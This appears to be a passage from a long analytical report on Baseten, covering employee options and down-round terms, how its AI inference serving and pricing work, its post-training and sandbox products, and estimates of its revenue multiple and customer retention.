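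The headline valuation can also mislead in a job offer. A recruiter who multiplies 10,000 options by $26.77 gets about $268,000, but this ignores what the employee must pay for the shares. If another company bought Baseten for $30 billion, with no further shares issued, an employee with an exercise price of $17.16 would gain $9.61 a share, or about $96,000 on 10,000 options before tax.

If the buyer paid $26 billion instead, the investors who had bought at $30 billion would get more by taking their money back under an ordinary liquidation preference than by sharing in the sale. The employee's gain would fall by 39 percent, to about $58,500, even though Baseten's price was only 13 percent lower. So even a gap as narrow as Baseten's matters to someone who joins after the round. Employees who joined earlier have lower exercise prices, so their gains depend much less on whether Baseten keeps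 its headline valuation.

### When a later price is lower

In a down round, a company sells shares for less than it did in the previous round. If the previous round had two prices, a new price between them is a gain for some investors and a loss for others. If Aaru next sold shares at a $700 million valuation, Redpoint's cheaper shares would show a gain, but anyone who had bought at $1 billion would have a loss, and the press would probably call it a down round. For Baseten, this could happen at a valuation between $26 billion and $30 billion.

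Investors normally have some protection against a down round. Anti-dilution terms lower the price at which their preferred shares convert into common ones, so each preferred share becomes slightly more than one common share. This may be one reason the cheaper tranche tends to come first. If the more expensive tranche came first, the second sale could trigger the protection on the shares just sold, unless their buyers agreed to waive it.

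The usual version of the protection, called broad-based weighted average, multiplies the old conversion price by (A + B) / (A + C). A is the number of shares before the new round, B is the number the new investment would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it actually buys. Suppose Baseten, in the same example, later raised $2 billion at $24 a share. A is about 1,121 million, B is 75 million and C is 83 million. The conversion price of the most expensive shares falls from $26.77 to $26.58, so their owners, who hold 56 million shares, receive about 0.4 million more. Under a "full ratchet", a much harsher and rarer term, the conversion price would fall to $24 and they would receive about 6.5 million more. Baseten's certificate of incorporation should show which version applies.

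With the ordinary version, a mild down round adds only trivial dilution and does more harm to employees' options. If a preferred share sells for $24 and is still worth 56 percent more than a common share, the common share is worth about $15.40. Anyone with an exercise price of $17.16 would have to pay more for the shares than they were worth. To keep its staff, the company often has to grant new options or lower the exercise price of the old ones.

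It is not unusual for investors to exit a startup at a price below its last private valuation. EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026) reports that this happened to 10 of the 15 unicorns that exited in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison used pre-money valuations, which exclude the money raised in the last round. Companies normally advertise the higher post-money valuation, and at least 10 of the exits would have fallen below that. The sample is small and covers only one quarter, and companies in trouble may be more likely to accept a low offer. The figures also don't separate two-price rounds from others. They can't be used to estimate the probability that Baseten will exit below $30 billion, but they are a good reason not to treat that valuation as a minimum.

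### Questions to ask

An employee with an offer that includes options should ask the company:

- How many shares are there on a fully diluted basis? Without this number, 10,000 options could be a large stake or a negligible one.
- What is the exercise price, when was the appraisal done, and has the company raised money since? An offer made between a funding round and the new appraisal may not yet have a final exercise price.
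- How much of the last round came in at each valuation, and which price did the appraiser use?
- How much do investors receive before common shareholders if the company is sold? Baseten has raised more than $5 billion, so ordinary preferences could come to about that much.
- How long do employees have to exercise their options after they leave? Ninety days is common, and the cost can be more than a person has in savings.

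Someone considering an investment at the higher price needs to know whether the cheaper shares carry the same rights and what the lead paid on average across all tranches. Lehot advises asking the lead directly what happened between the two prices. Another useful question is how much of its own money the lead invested at the higher price. If Sands Capital and Altimeter made a large part of their investment in Baseten at the $30 billion valuation, two investors who already knew the company were willing to pay the headline price. If they bought only at $26 billion, the higher valuation reflects only the judgment of other investors, who may have had less information and less power to negotiate.

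## What Baseten sells and how it runs AI models

Customers could download most of the models Baseten runs, and much of the software for running them, for free. Investors who value the company at up to $30 billion are therefore assuming that running models well is hard enough for customers to keep paying someone else to do it. Part of the difficulty is inside the GPU, the kind of chip most AI models run on, and part is in keeping many GPUs busy as demand rises and falls.

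### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a function fails. The assistant sends Baseten the question and the relevant code, about 2,000 tokens in all, and the model replies with 500. AI companies measure and price text in tokens, each of which is a short word or part of one.

According to Baseten's documentation, the request first reaches a gateway that checks the customer's access key. A routing layer then picks a group of machines running the model and passes the request to one of the copies there, known as replicas. If every replica is full, the request normally waits in a queue. If the queue grows too long, Baseten rejects new requests and the customer's application has to try again later. For most requests, routing takes far less time than running the model.

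The model works in two stages. During prefill, it processes all 2,000 tokens of the prompt together and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. Baseten can send each token as it is produced, so the programmer can start reading before the answer is complete. If the programmer closes the window before then, the routing layer detects the broken connection and stops the work, which frees the GPU for other requests.

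### Why decode is slow

Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. It has about 70 billion parameters, which take up about 70 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's B200, one of the GPUs Baseten rents out, has about 180 gigabytes of memory and can read roughly 8,000 gigabytes a second. The times below assume the chip's rated speeds, which real systems don't reach.

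To produce one token, the GPU has to read nearly all the parameters from its memory, which takes about 8.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. The B200 can do about 4,500 trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic takes only 0.03 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Engineers describe this process as limited by memory bandwidth. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would barely speed it up.

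In prefill, by contrast, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. The GPU reads the parameters once and uses them for all 2,000 tokens of the prompt, so the reading still takes 8.8 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes about 62.

Decode also depends on the key-value cache. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it produces a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine which are relevant, then uses their values. The GPU stores these keys and values because they don't change as the text grows. Without this cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

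The cache takes up a lot of memory. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache needs about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 0.82 gigabytes for the full 2,500 tokens of the programmer's request. The GPU has to read the cache too, so each step takes about 8.9 milliseconds. One user with a whole B200 would get about 113 tokens a second and wait 4.4 seconds for the complete answer.

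### Getting more answers out of one GPU

Serving one user at a time would waste almost all of an expensive chip's capacity. *The efficient frontier of LLM inference* (Kiely, 2026), a post on Baseten's blog, divides ways to use the chip more efficiently into two groups. Changing the batch size, quantization (using lower-precision numbers) or the way a model is split across several GPUs involves trade-offs. Better low-level code, speculative decoding and running prefill and decode on separate machines can improve both speed and capacity.

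Batching brings the largest gain. If the GPU handles 64 requests together, it reads the parameters once per step for all of them, plus a separate key-value cache for each. In the example, it reads 70 gigabytes of parameters and about 52 of cache, which takes 15.3 milliseconds. Each user gets about 65 tokens a second instead of 113, but the GPU's total output rises to about 4,200 tokens a second, 37 times as much. The B200's memory limits the batch size to about 130 requests of this length, or far fewer long ones.

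In simple batching, the GPU waits for the longest answer in a group before starting the next group, so the places freed by shorter answers stay empty. Continuous batching checks for free places after every token and fills them with the next requests in the queue. For language models that run on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, Baseten suggests starting with 32 to 128 simultaneous requests per replica.

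Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. If the parameters in the example took half a byte each and the cached numbers one byte, the GPU would have half as much to read, each step would take about 7.7 milliseconds, and there would be memory for more users. Rounding can make the model's answers slightly worse, so somebody has to test the result on the customer's own task. *AI inference startup Baseten closes $150M investment backed by CapitalG* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) describes a quantization tool on Baseten's platform.

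Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. If the small model guesses four tokens and each guess has an 80 percent chance of being accepted, a pass yields on average 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4 tokens instead of one. With the right acceptance rule, using the small model doesn't change the quality of the answers. The benefit shrinks as the batch grows, because there is less idle arithmetic to use. With 64 requests, checking the guesses raises the arithmetic time from about 2 milliseconds per pass to 10. Baseten lists speculative decoding among the features it offers to makers of coding tools.

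Baseten also saves computation by reusing the caches of earlier prompts. A coding agent typically resends the whole conversation at each step, with a little added at the end. If the GPU still holds the keys and values for the first 1,800 of 2,000 tokens, it only has to process the last 200. This works only if the request reaches a replica that has the right cache, so Baseten sends requests from the same session to the same replica. It does this automatically for some popular coding agents, including Claude Code.

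Large systems can also run prefill and decode on separate machines. When the two share a GPU, a 50,000-token prompt stalls everyone else's answers for at least the 1.6 seconds of arithmetic it needs, unless the software splits the prompt into pieces. Separate machines avoid this, and engineers can adjust the number of each kind to the mix of prompts and answers. However, the key-value cache then has to cross the network. For the programmer's prompt, the cache is about 0.66 gigabytes, which takes about 13 milliseconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. That delay is small for a busy service, but a small service rarely benefits enough to justify the extra complexity.

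### How large the gains are in practice

Most published figures on Baseten's performance come from the company and its suppliers. Google Cloud reports that Baseten raised throughput by more than 60 percent for the Palmyra models from Writer, which builds AI tools for businesses. It attributes the gain to TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models. It also says Baseten uses Nvidia's Dynamo, which can separate prefill from decode, to run DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 on B200s. Nvidia reports that Baseten cut the response time of the largest models, such as DeepSeek-R1, by up to 38 percent.

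Baseten has published engineering posts on making a language model 33 percent faster with 8-bit numbers and on running Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model, at 140 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The first result is a useful check on the calculations above. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data to read, which could in theory make the model 100 percent faster, but the actual gain was 33 percent.

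These figures show that the techniques work, but they're weak evidence that Baseten is better at them than anyone else. Nvidia is both a supplier and a shareholder. Google rents servers to Baseten, and Google's parent company owns CapitalG, another shareholder. "Up to 38 percent" is also a best case, and results like these usually combine several changes at once. According to SiliconANGLE, Baseten itself claimed in September 2025 to be up to 50 percent faster than competing products. None of these figures compares Baseten with a competent rival running the same model on the same chips, which is the comparison that matters for the valuation.

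vLLM and SGLang, another open-source program of the same kind, both offer continuous batching, quantization, speculative decoding, prompt caching and separate prefill and decode. Anyone can use them for free, and Baseten runs customers' models on both. So Baseten can't rely on having the techniques to itself. What it can sell is the skill of choosing and tuning them for a particular model, and the work of keeping the result running. A customer who brings custom code doesn't get all of this automatically, since Baseten's documentation specifies that such deployments don't receive its engine optimizations by default.

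### Starting and stopping replicas

Demand for a model can double within a minute, but starting a new replica may take several minutes. To add replicas before the running ones are full, Baseten's autoscaler averages the number of unfinished requests over the last 60 seconds and compares it with what the running replicas can handle. In an example from Baseten's documentation, each replica can take 10 requests at once and the customer has set a target of 70 percent, so the autoscaler assigns seven requests to each replica in its calculation. With 25 requests in progress, it divides 25 by seven and rounds up to four replicas. The spare 30 percent of capacity is for new requests that arrive while more replicas start.

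To start a replica, Baseten has to find a free GPU, copy the software to it, copy the model's parameters and load them into the GPU's memory. Large models are hundreds of gigabytes in size, so Baseten keeps copies of the parameters close to the GPUs. If a customer's model shares files with the model it was built from, Baseten copies only the files that differ. Sacra puts the startup time at under 10 seconds for models of up to 20 gigabytes. Larger models take longer, and all models take longer to start when GPUs are scarce.

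Baseten is slower to remove replicas than to add them. By default, it waits 15 minutes after demand falls and then removes at most half of them, so going from eight replicas to one takes 45 minutes. On its own software for large language models, it waits five minutes and removes at most a fifth at a time, because a replica that shuts down loses its key-value caches, which take a lot of computation to rebuild.

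Customers can let the number of replicas fall to zero and pay nothing until the next request, which then has to wait for a replica to start. Baseten's pricing page, *Pricing built for growth*, says customers "do not pay for idle time", but this is true only when no replica is running. Customers pay by the minute for startup, for the 15-minute wait before an idle replica shuts down, and for any replica they keep on overnight so that the first user in the morning gets a quick answer. Customers therefore pay for most of the spare capacity on dedicated GPUs, while Baseten pays for it on shared models, which are priced by the token.

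### Eighteen clouds

Baseten runs on public clouds such as Amazon's and Google's rather than operating its own data centers, according to the investment firm Contrary Research. It used 10 cloud providers in September 2025 and 18 by June 2026. By then it had 87 clusters (groups of connected machines) around the world and was handling more than a billion inference calls a day, an average of nearly 12,000 a second.

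Baseten also reported in June that inference volume had grown 40-fold in a year and revenue 20-fold, so each unit of volume brought in about half as much revenue as a year earlier. A "call" is an imprecise unit, though, because sorting one email and writing a long program may each count as one.

Using many clouds helps Baseten find GPUs when they are scarce and run workloads where capacity is cheaper. It also makes failures less damaging, because Baseten runs deployments on several clusters and clouds at once and moves work elsewhere if a provider loses capacity. This is difficult to do well because every cloud has its own networking, hardware faults and contracts. A customer who wanted the same protection without Baseten would have to repeat most of that work.

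The protection isn't complete. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for models deployed in single US cluster* (2026) records that Baseten reported errors for dedicated models in one American cluster on 30 November, three days before the funding announcement. Pingoru, which tracks outages, lists five other incidents that month. Four affected shared models and one affected the website where customers manage their models. outages.live's *Elevated errors for Kimi-K3 on Model APIs* (2026) records an earlier incident, on 5 November, that affected shared models but not dedicated ones. In total, five of the seven incidents affected shared models and only one affected dedicated GPUs. Pingoru classed most of the incidents it listed as minor, and the lists don't show how many requests failed.

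### Shared models and dedicated GPUs

Baseten's simplest product is Model APIs, a set of open-weight models that many customers share. (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) Customers pay by the token, usually at a higher price for the answer than for the prompt, because decode uses the GPU less efficiently than prefill. The prices below are from eesel AI's *A deep dive into Baseten pricing in 2026*. Vercel, which resells access to Baseten, lists the same prices for three of them in *Baseten models*. The last column is the price of 1,000 requests like the programmer's, each with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out.

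| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 example requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 | $3.96 | $4.62 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $5.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $13.50 |

The most expensive model costs 30 times as much as the cheapest for the same amount of text. Baseten's revenue could therefore change greatly if customers switched models, even if the number of calls stayed the same.

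Baseten passes on part of the saving from prompt caching to customers. Vercel lists GLM-5.3 at $0.14 per million cached input tokens, a tenth of the normal rate. If 1,800 of the programmer's 2,000 tokens are already in the cache, 1,000 requests cost $2.73 instead of $5.00. Vercel also lists speeds of 78 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 147 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Baseten's Dedicated Inference gives a customer its own replicas on dedicated GPUs, billed by the minute. Prices range from about 1 cent a minute for a T4, an old and small GPU, to 16.6 cents a minute ($9.98 an hour) for a B200. An H100 costs 10.8 cents a minute, or $6.50 an hour. Running one B200 continuously for 30 days costs about $7,200. The basic plan has no monthly fee. Larger customers can negotiate discounts, so companies such as Cursor probably pay less than these prices.

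### Post-training and the purchase of Parsed

Post-training is further training of an existing model, for example on a company's own data. It matters to Baseten mainly because a customer that has trained its own version of an open-weight model then needs somewhere to run it, and can't simply switch to the same model on another company's shared service.

In December 2025, Baseten bought Parsed, a post-training startup that was already working with some of Baseten's customers. This gave it a research team with experience in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

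Baseten's main post-training product is Loops, a set of programming tools. The customer supplies the data and the scoring rules, and Baseten runs the machines. Baseten's *Loops* documentation describes LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A typical table of parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. LoRA might instead train two tables of 8,192 by 16, which together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. This makes training much cheaper, though it can limit how much the model learns.

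For reinforcement learning, Loops uses two groups of GPUs, called the sampler and the trainer. The sampler generates answers, which are then scored, while the trainer adjusts the model and sends the new version back to the sampler. Baseten can scale the two groups separately, so generating answers doesn't take computing power from training. This helps with agents, whose attempts at a task may take many steps. When it announced Loops, Baseten said other systems stop sampling whenever a new version arrives, which either slows the work or leaves the trainer training on out-of-date answers.

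Customers can rent shared or dedicated capacity for Loops, run their own training code on Baseten's GPUs, or have Baseten's researchers train a model with them. According to CostBench's *Baseten Pricing 2026*, Baseten charges for training by the minute, as it does for dedicated GPUs. Baseten's training page, *Outperform closed models with your own*, gives no separate price for Loops or the researchers' time.

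The same page quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, the legal AI company, on a project to review documents for mergers. Reinforcement learning on the open-weight model Qwen3.5 raised the share of quality criteria it met from 29.9 to 63.0 percent. Separately, better software around a model raised the score from 23.3 to 62.4 percent, and it isn't clear that this gain required any training. Both results come from a satisfied customer on Baseten's website, so they show what post-training can do on a good project but are weak evidence of what it does on an average one.

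### joey-1 and the other decision models

Baseten has also begun to train its own models. On 29 October 2026 it released joey-1, which takes a list of possible answers from the user, such as the departments that might handle a complaint, and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. It therefore needs a prefill but almost no decode, which makes it fast and cheap. PyTorchKR's *Baseten, 입력 1M 토큰당 $0.01인 2B 결정 모델 joey-1 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports a price of $0.01 per million input tokens, or $1 for 50,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each, and a typical response time of 20 milliseconds for a request of that size.

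Baseten suggests using joey-1 for easy decisions and passing a case to a larger model only when joey-1's confidence is low. How well this works depends on the task. Joey-1's published score of 63.30 comes from the public part of a benchmark. On the private part, which determines the ranking, it scored 35.91 and placed 149th of 247 entries. It scored 10.2 on a test of unfamiliar subjects. A low rank is expected for a model with only 2 billion parameters, but the published score overstates its performance.

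Baseten's larger decision models do better. Bison-1, released on 20 November, has 31 billion parameters. In a second article, *Baseten Launches Bison-1 and Groundhog-1*, Faisal (2026) reports that it came first of 19 models in a different ranking, one point ahead of the runner-up. All of these models are open-weight, so other companies can run them too. At a cent per million tokens, joey-1 would need enormous volumes to bring in noticeable revenue, so it is probably worth more as an advertisement for Baseten's post-training.

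### Grid, Sandboxes and the purchase of Blaxel

Grid is for companies whose programmers use AI coding agents. An administrator chooses which models the agents may use, gives each team access to some of them and sets monthly spending limits. A related tool, Baseten Switch, runs on an individual programmer's computer and can redirect requests from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to open-weight models on Baseten. It also compares the cost with an estimate of what Anthropic or OpenAI would have charged. Baseten's documentation lists no separate price for Grid. Both products can bring in revenue indirectly by moving work to models that Baseten runs.

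Baseten also offers Sandboxes, which give each agent an isolated environment for running the code it writes. The isolation is meant to keep faulty or malicious code from reaching other customers' data. Sacra describes the product as in private preview.

Baseten sped up this work by buying Blaxel, a startup that builds such environments, after the June funding round. TNW's *Baseten buys Blaxel, a startup that builds sandboxes for AI agents* reports that the companies did not disclose the terms. Blaxel runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which can pause when the agent is idle and resume in 25 milliseconds. The purchase also gave Baseten a file system that agents can share and controls over which outside services they can reach. Blaxel doesn't charge for computing while a sandbox is paused, but Baseten has not yet published a price for its own version.

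In a post on Baseten's website, Blaxel's team argues that agents should run close to the models they call, because they make so many calls that small network delays add up. This is true of agents that take many short steps, but a few milliseconds of delay hardly matter when the model spends 30 seconds reasoning before each step. One customer, Sapiom, has run hundreds of millions of agent tasks on Blaxel. Whether Baseten's inference customers will also buy its sandboxes is still unknown.

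### How a customer chooses

A new customer with modest or unpredictable traffic usually does best with a shared model. The customer has nothing to set up and pays nothing when nobody uses the product. But the customer has to choose from the models on offer, shares capacity with other customers and, judging by November's incidents, may see more faults.

As traffic grows, dedicated GPUs become cheaper than the shared service. Morph's *Baseten Pricing* (2026) warns that people often compare GPU prices directly with per-token prices, which makes no sense without knowing how many tokens the GPU produces. One way to compare them is to work out how much traffic would cost the same either way. Suppose a model like GLM-5.3 needs eight B200s, which together cost about $80 an hour. The programmer's request costs half a cent on the shared service, so $80 would buy 16,000 of them. Dedicated GPUs are therefore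 cheaper if the customer sends more than 16,000 such requests an hour, or about 4.4 a second, provided the GPUs can handle that many.

In practice the threshold is usually higher. Baseten recommends at least two replicas for customers that need a backup, which doubles the threshold to about 8.9 requests a second. Prompt caching also raises it by lowering the price of the shared service, although caching lets dedicated GPUs handle more requests too. Low traffic at night also raises it, because replicas that stay on cost the same whether or not anyone uses them. A negotiated discount would lower the threshold.

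Customers also choose dedicated GPUs for reasons other than cost. A customer generally needs them if it has its own post-trained model, must keep its data in a particular country, or can't let a surge in another company's traffic slow down its product.

It makes sense for a company to run the model on its own servers if it already has GPUs or has committed to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider. It can still pay Baseten, which offers a version of its software for customers' own servers and another that sends the overflow to Baseten's cloud. It can instead use vLLM or SGLang without paying Baseten, but then it needs engineers to tune the model, find spare GPUs when demand jumps and fix failures at any hour. For a company with one small model, those engineers' salaries could easily exceed Baseten's bill. For a company that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on inference,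 the salaries are a minor expense, so Baseten's largest customers are the best able to leave.

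## Checking the revenue behind the valuation

Baseten publishes its revenue growth rates but not its revenue. The only dollar figures come from outsiders, and the latest is from spring 2026. To compare the $30 billion valuation with revenue, a reader has to multiply one of those figures by the growth Baseten has reported since.

### Growth rates from Baseten, dollar figures from outsiders

Srivastava told Fortune in September 2025 that revenue had grown more than tenfold in twelve months. TBPN Digest's *Baseten raises $303M Series D at $5B valuation* (2026), a summary of a January interview, also gives tenfold growth. In June Baseten said revenue had grown about 20-fold over the previous year. In December, according to Faisal, the company said its annual recurring revenue (ARR), current revenue projected over a year, had tripled since the June round.

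In a No Priors podcast episode of 1 May, *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on the AI Inference Crunch* (2026), co-host Sarah Guo said Baseten had grown 30-fold in a year and expected more than $1 billion of revenue in 2026. Guo's firm, Conviction, was one of the three lead investors in the June round. Srivastava disputed neither number. But Guo didn't specify what had grown 30-fold, and it may have been usage. The 20-fold figure is safer because Baseten published it and applied it to revenue.

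Sacra estimates that annualized revenue was $200 million in December 2025 and $600 million in March 2026. *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) gives the same amounts and says ARR "reportedly" reached $600 million "after a strong month for growth". Neither account names a source, and both may come from the same leak. Kaye, writing for Reuters in June, repeated the 20-fold growth figure but gave no dollar amount.

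The two accounts may also disagree about the date. Renbarger and Weber, writing on 29 May, say that ARR was $200 million "at the start of the quarter". Read literally, that means 1 April, so revenue would have reached $600 million in April or May, after the March date that Sacra gives. The date matters because the tripling that Baseten reported in December started from June. A May figure would be close to June's, but a March figure could be well below it for a company growing this fast.

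### From revenue to a multiple

A revenue multiple is the valuation divided by annualized revenue (ARR). If Baseten's ARR was $600 million in June and has since tripled, it is now $1.8 billion. The multiple would then be 16.7 at a $30 billion valuation and 14.4 at $26 billion, down from 21.7 in June, when the valuation was $13 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other June ARR figures.

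| ARR in June | ARR in December | Multiple at $26 billion | Multiple at $30 billion | June multiple at $13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.5 billion | 17.3 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| $600 million | $1.8 billion | 14.4 | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| $800 million | $2.4 billion | 10.8 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | 8.7 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 7.2 | 8.3 | 10.8 |

At $30 billion, the multiple in the bottom row is less than half the multiple in the top row, and Baseten has published nothing that rules out any of the rows. The word "tripled" adds a smaller uncertainty. If the true increase was 2.8-fold, the multiple in the $600 million row would be 17.9 instead of 16.7.

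In every row, the multiple fell by 23 percent between the two rounds, because the headline valuation rose 2.3-fold while ARR rose threefold. By the outside estimates, the multiple was higher still in January, at 25, when Baseten was valued at $5 billion on $200 million of revenue. Investors have therefore paid less for each dollar of Baseten's revenue in each successive round. This is some evidence that enthusiasm alone didn't drive the valuation from $5 billion to $30 billion, but it isn't evidence that the first multiple was reasonable. For comparison, Fireworks (2026), a competing inference company, announced a July round at no more than 17.5 times its annualized revenue.

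The calculation also doesn't subtract cash. If the valuation is post-money, subtracting the new $3 billion leaves about $27 billion, or 15 times revenue of $1.8 billion. Subtracting whatever remains of the $1.5 billion raised in June would lower the multiple a little further.

A revenue multiple does not measure costs. One sceptical investor told Renbarger and Weber that venture firms seemed to be applying a multiple and "assuming the margin doesn't matter".

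### Narrowing down the June figure

Baseten's growth pattern is one reason to think its ARR was above $600 million in June. If Sacra's dates are right, a June figure of $600 million would mean that revenue tripled in the first quarter, stopped growing for three months and then tripled again in just over five months. Some pause is possible, especially if March was unusually good or Baseten ran short of GPUs. A complete stop is less likely, and it would be odd for investors to more than double the valuation during one. But if ARR reached $600 million in May rather than March, there was no pause and this argument fails.

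Guo's remark about 2026 revenue allows a second check. Suppose annualized revenue rose at a steady percentage rate from $200 million at New Year to $600 million at the end of March, stayed there until the end of June, tripled by the end of November and then levelled off. Baseten would take in about $850 million over the calendar year, short of $1 billion. To reach $1 billion on the same pattern, annualized revenue in June would have to have been about $740 million. It would then be about $2.2 billion now, and a $30 billion valuation would be 13.5 times that. This check relies on a forecast an investor made in May, and people in the industry sometimes say "revenue" when they mean the annualized rate.

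Revenue can also be estimated by working forward from 2025. If it was $200 million in December 2025 after growing tenfold in a year, it was $20 million in December 2024. Growth at a constant monthly rate between those dates would put it at about $63 million in June 2025, and 20 times that is nearly $1.3 billion. This is probably too high, because growth seems to have sped up during 2025, which would make the June 2025 figure lower. If that figure was $30 million, for instance, twentyfold growth would give exactly $600 million a year later.

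Both calculations depend on the unsourced $200 million, so they aren't independent of the estimates they are meant to test. Still, both point to revenue above $600 million, which looks like a cautious base. The multiple of about 17 at the headline valuation is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the true multiple could be nearer 10. The main risk is that the multiple is too low because the $600 million was wrong from the start or came from a single exceptional month.

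### What ARR means when customers pay by use

ARR began as a measure for subscription software. A company that signs a one-year contract for $1.2 million owes that money whether or not its staff use the software, so the seller can count on it for a year. Baseten's customers mostly pay by the token or the minute and have made no such commitment.

For such a business, ARR is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If Baseten billed $150 million in November, its ARR would be $1.8 billion, even if customers hadn't committed to spending that much again in December. Some larger customers may have agreed to minimum spending in exchange for discounts, but Baseten hasn't disclosed how much revenue such agreements cover.

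The choice of month affects ARR. March has 31 days and February has 28, so a business with the same usage every day would report ARR almost 11 percent higher in March. A customer's one-time $2 million post-training job would add $24 million to that month's ARR, unless the company excludes such work. Baseten hasn't published how it calculates ARR.

For a company growing this fast, ARR is also far above the revenue it has actually earned. On the cautious pattern described above, Baseten would have earned about $710 million in the twelve months to the end of November, and $30 billion is 42 times that. Neither 42 nor the ARR multiple of 17 is definitive, because much of the past year's revenue came when the business was a fraction of its present size, and using ARR means assuming that usage will at least stay where it is.

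That assumption may prove too pessimistic. A threefold rise in the 164 days between the two announcements is about 22 percent a month, and if growth continues at even a quarter of that pace, Baseten's revenue over the next year will be well over $1.8 billion. But a customer can cut its bill within days by switching to a smaller model, caching more of its prompts or sending the work to another provider. If Baseten sold subscriptions, it would have until the contract ended to respond.

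### Net dollar retention

Net dollar retention measures what last year's customers pay now, as a percentage of what they paid then. It counts increases, cuts and departures but leaves out customers who joined during the year. At 100 percent, the increases exactly offset the cuts and departures.

TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models* reports that Baseten said in December its net dollar retention had topped 400 percent. Srivastava had already given "like 400%" as the annual figure on No Priors in May, so the number comes from the company. Blackbird says Baseten's retention is among the strongest it has seen in a decade of investing, but gives no percentage.

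A company can reach 400 percent revenue retention even while losing customers. Suppose a hypothetical company had ten customers a year ago. The largest paid $500,000 a month and the other nine paid $100,000 each, for a total of $1.4 million. The largest now pays $4.7 million a month, three of the other nine have left, and the remaining six pay $150,000 each. The total is now $5.6 million, or 400 percent of what the same group paid a year ago. Without the largest customer, retention would be 100 percent. If all ten customers had quadrupled their spending, retention would also be 400 percent, but the business would be much safer.

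Young customers can raise the figure just as much. A startup that spent $5,000 on a trial last November and $100,000 this November, after launching its product, has a retention rate of 2,000 percent. The added revenue is real, but a customer can move from a trial to full use only once, so the startup's rate will almost certainly be much lower next year.

Baseten's retention figure and growth rate together imply that most of its revenue comes from new customers. Revenue rose about 20-fold in the year to June. If the customers of June 2025 were paying four times as much by the end of that year, they accounted for about 20 percent of revenue (4/20), and customers who joined during the year accounted for the other 80 percent. On the $600 million estimate, that is about $120 million from older customers and $480 million from newer ones.

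By December the revenue split between older and newer customers had probably become more even. A rise from $200 million to $1.8 billion is ninefold, so with retention of 400 percent, older customers would account for 44 percent of revenue. This estimate is rough because companies define retention differently. Some leave out very small customers, and some project one quarter's growth over a year, which turns 41 percent quarterly growth into retention of about 400 percent. On any of these definitions, a large part of Baseten's revenue comes from customers who haven't yet had a full year in which to leave.

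Srivastava also said on the podcast that none of Baseten's top 30 customers had ever left. If he meant the 30 largest customers today, the claim is close to true by definition, since a customer that had left would not be on the list. If he meant every customer that has ever been in the top 30, the claim is much stronger, though many of them have not been customers for long. Under either reading, it doesn't cover a customer that keeps an account but moves most of its work elsewhere.

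Baseten has a reasonable explanation for high retention. Srivastava said that about 95 percent of the tokens it processed were on dedicated deployments, and that almost all the customers using those deployments had modified the model they were running, which makes it harder to leave. Renbarger and Weber are less confident, noting that inference companies sell similar products and that customers may keep switching to whichever is cheapest.

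### How much depends on a few customers

Baseten has not disclosed what share of its revenue comes from its largest customer or its ten largest, and no reliable estimate has appeared. The customer names it publishes are a poor guide to which customers spend the most. TrustList lists Canva, Coinbase, Datadog and HubSpot from the December announcement. These are large companies, but AI is only part of what each sells, and any of them could be running a single small feature on Baseten. A startup with a few hundred employees could easily spend more if its whole product consists of calls to a model.

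Baseten's largest customers are probably AI application companies. Srivastava said in May that they made about 99 percent of Baseten's inference calls, compared with about 1 percent for established enterprises running their own AI. Of the application companies Baseten has named, Cursor and Lovable, which builds software from written descriptions, are obvious candidates because coding agents use so many tokens. Many doctors use Abridge to write up notes and OpenEvidence to answer medical questions throughout the working day. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, has a great many users, though only some use its AI features.

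Many of these companies are also young, fast-growing and partly dependent on venture capital. A bad year for AI startups could therefore reduce spending by several of Baseten's largest customers at once, which limits the protection Baseten gets from having many customers.

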